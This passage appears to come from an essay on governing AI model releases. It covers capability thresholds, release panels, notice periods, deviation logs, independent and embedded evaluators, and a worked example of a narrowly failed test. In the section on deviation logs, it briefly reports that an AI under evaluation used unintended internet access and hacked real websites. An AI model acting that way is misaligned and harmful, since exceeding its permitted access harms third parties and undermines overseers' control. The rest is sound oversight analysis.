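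Dated drafts would help in several of these cases. A draft from 2025 that tied OpenAI's safeguards to long-range autonomy would support its account of what it had always meant. An Anthropic employee's recollection that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025 is weaker evidence of the same kind.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz expects companies to work around a threshold when a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat the threshold as crossed when the danger is obvious. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions recently, but he wants companies to honour thresholds even when a crossing doesn't seem to count, because people in a hurry to launch will rationalize.

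### Judgment that can tighten but not loosen

A developer can commit in advance to the criteria a model must pass and also let a panel block the release or demand more safeguards, but not approve a model that fails them. The panel could still act on a surprise like the laboratory planning software.

Suppose, as before, that a dangerous model passes a test 20 percent of the time and a safe one 90 percent. A panel judging independently would approve half of dangerous models and 90 percent of safe ones.

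| What a release requires | Dangerous models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| A pass on the test | 20% | 90% |
| The panel's approval | 50% | 90% |
| Both | 10% | 81% |
| Either | 60% | 99% |

Requiring a model to pass both the test and the panel's review cuts the number of dangerous releases in half compared with the test alone, but nearly doubles the share of safe models that the developer holds back. If the panel can approve models that failed the test but never blocks one that passed, the last row of the table applies.

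Criminal justice research gives a reason to distrust overrides. *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2009) found three studies in which evaluators could adjust a formula's score, and the adjustments made the predictions less accurate in all three. If release panels are no better, a panel that can only tighten the criteria will cause needless delays, and one that can also loosen them will let dangerous models through as well.

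Mowshowitz's main objection to a ban on loosening is that companies will never make a rule strict if they can never loosen it. But the ban could cover only the model under review, and the company could still loosen the rule for later models through a slower process. Anthropic already has half of this arrangement, since its policy says it may pause even when no rule requires it. But its executives can also propose a looser rule for a model they have already tested.

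### Notice periods and deviation logs

The slower process could be a notice period. A stricter criterion would apply at once, but a looser one would apply only after it had been public for, say, 90 days. A developer that wanted to relax a rule for a finished model would have to delay the launch, so it would do so only if it wanted the change badly. Under a 90-day rule, Anthropic's May 2025 change would have taken effect in mid-August, and the company would have had to launch under the older security standard or wait.

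The United States Constitution uses a delay to handle a similar conflict of interest. A change to congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election, so voters have a say first. American regulators normally follow the opposite rule from the one proposed here. They must publish a new regulation at least 30 days before it takes effect, but regulations that relieve a restriction are exempt. That exemption makes sense when notice protects the companies that have to comply, but a safety framework protects people outside the company, who need warning when it becomes looser. These examples show that institutions can work with such delays, but they are not evidence that delays lead to better decisions about AI.

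Waiting three months to fix a badly wrong rule could be harmful, so the developer could allow exceptions if an outside body approves them. Companies might also loosen their rules early, before any model is close to a threshold. This is less worrying because nobody would know which model the change would help, and critics would have time to object.

A deviation log records each departure from the rules, who allowed it, why, and what results they had already seen. Functional safety engineers keep such records, and Anthropic's list of the four ways it fell short of its first policy was a modest version. Anthropic concluded from the list that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. It has since given employees more ways to report or ask about possible violations.

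Exceptions can become routine even when they are written down. NASA signed waivers for the O-rings, and each safe flight made the next waiver easier. Whoever keeps the log should therefore compare every exception with the original limit as well as the previous exception.

The log also leaves out any deviation the company fails to notice. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Outsiders with access to the raw records could search for such deviations, but they would need to know what to look for.

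### A fixed standard for an open argument

A developer can set the standard of argument it must meet before release without specifying its tests in advance. Criminal courts similarly apply a standard of proof set by law to evidence that varies from case to case. Anthropic takes this approach when it recommends a "strong argument" to the industry, because it cannot yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

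Anthropic acknowledges the main objection, that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. Unlike the prosecution in a trial, a developer usually decides for itself whether its argument is strong enough.

Fourteen people died when a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the design flaws that probably caused the fire.

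A developer can reduce this danger by spelling out what a "strong" argument must contain. It could require every argument to name the results that would defeat it and include the best case against release, written by someone whose job is to oppose it. Someone else should then judge the argument. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February research assessment but found the evidence in the report inadequate. A standard of argument is worth having only if a developer can fail it even when the developer's conclusion is probably right, because the next weak argument may support a false conclusion.

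### Scores before discussion

Psychologists who assess whether a prisoner or patient is likely to become violent often use structured professional judgment. With one common tool, the HCR-20, they rate 20 set items about the person's history, present condition and future circumstances, then judge how serious the risk is without using a formula to combine the ratings. Rating every item stops them from basing their opinion on one vivid fact, and the final step lets them allow for something unusual. In Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's comparison, structured judgment was more accurate than unstructured judgment but less accurate than statistical formulas.

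A release panel could work in the same way. Before any discussion, its members would privately answer set questions, such as how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities and how much the model would help a novice. They would then compare and discuss their answers and score again. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests this procedure, known as a Delphi study, as one way for outsiders to grade companies' frameworks on seven criteria.

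The first round preserves disagreement that a meeting can hide. Suppose seven panel members privately estimate the chance that a model would substantially help a novice build a weapon, and their answers are 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 30 and 40 percent. After an hour's discussion led by the chief executive, all seven write 5 percent. If the board saw only the final answers, it would not learn that two members had first given estimates at least six times as high.

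Panel members may still choose scores to fit a conclusion they already reached. The *Grading Rubric* also concedes that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively, so graders may score inconsistently. Wide disagreement is still useful to the decision-maker. The company can also include some questions it can answer later, such as how many attacks will get past the filters in the first month. If a panel member is always too optimistic about filters, the others can take this into account next time.

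### Giving the verdict to outsiders

All these arrangements work better if someone with no stake in the launch runs them. External reviewers usually read a developer's argument after it is finished. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and a regulator can have the legal power to block a release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before its public release is too late. Some of the worst risks arise when a company first uses the model internally. They also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. Embedded evaluators would also find the five checks far easier to apply, because they could find out when staff first saw a result and what was in earlier drafts of a rule.

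In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this kind of access to a METR team. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

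In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The rules for accountants would probably exclude some METR staff from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks cannot dismiss their supervisors the way Anthropic can dismiss METR.

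METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and relies on donations rather than fees from the companies it assesses. Anthropic could redact confidential information from METR's November assessment, but METR negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

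Outsiders still cannot check the redacted evidence. The chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in November. White replied for the company on 4 December that the information was too sensitive to share even with the committee (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). A regulator with the power to demand documents could check the evidence without publishing it.

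An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make evaluators more independent. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

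AI developers could adopt the same measures, although few qualified evaluators are available to assign, and a dangerous capability is harder to recheck than chimney emissions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes legally requiring developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, this would resemble Gujarat's old system. A regulator could instead assign the evaluators and decide what happens when they object, and it would then need less technical expertise of its own.

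Outsiders also have to use the powers they receive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes that it did not and thinks it should next time. METR reviewed the part on AI research anyway.

### A narrow fail under three designs

A hypothetical developer tests whether its model can repair 60 faulty laboratory procedures. If the model repairs 30 or more, it fails the test, and the developer must spend five weeks installing biology filters before release. The model scores 32. Its developers believe the marking is wrong, so they go through the 32 answers that the markers accepted and find five that would not work in a laboratory. Removing these would lower the score to 27, which is a pass.

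Under a strict rule, the score of 32 stands and the company installs the filters. If the developers are right, the company has delayed a safe model for five weeks, and the next model will face the same faulty marking. A strict rule can also lead to the opposite mistake. If the markers had wrongly rejected five good answers from a model that deserved 33, that model would have scored 28 and gone on sale without filters.

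Under open judgment, a panel of executives receives a memo that gives the score as 27 and approves the release. The errors reported by the developers were all real, but the developers looked only for errors that would help them, so nobody has checked the 28 answers that the markers rejected. If four of those would work, the correct score is 31, and the company has released a model that should have failed.

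A mixed design would set out a procedure for this situation before the test. Only outside reviewers could correct the marking, and they would have to re-mark all 60 answers, mixed with answers from human experts, without seeing the original marks. The panel could demand extra safeguards but could not waive a fail. Any change to the pass line would have to go through the 90-day notice period and would not apply to this model.

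The company starts building the filters the day the model fails, while the reviewers work. Two weeks later, the reviewers report that they have removed five marks and added four, for a score of 31. The model still fails, and it goes on sale with filters three weeks after that. The company publishes both scores and logs the marking errors. If the reviewers had reached a score of 28, the model would have passed, although the panel could still have insisted on the filters.

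The mixed design can still get the answer wrong. A model that can repair half of all such procedures will score 30 on average, but chance will often move its score by four in either direction. A safe model may therefore score 31 and be held back, or a dangerous one may score 28 and be released. A test with 240 procedures would halve this error as a share of the total. The reviewers may also share the developers' mistaken ideas about which repairs would work, and finding out would require trying the procedures in a laboratory.
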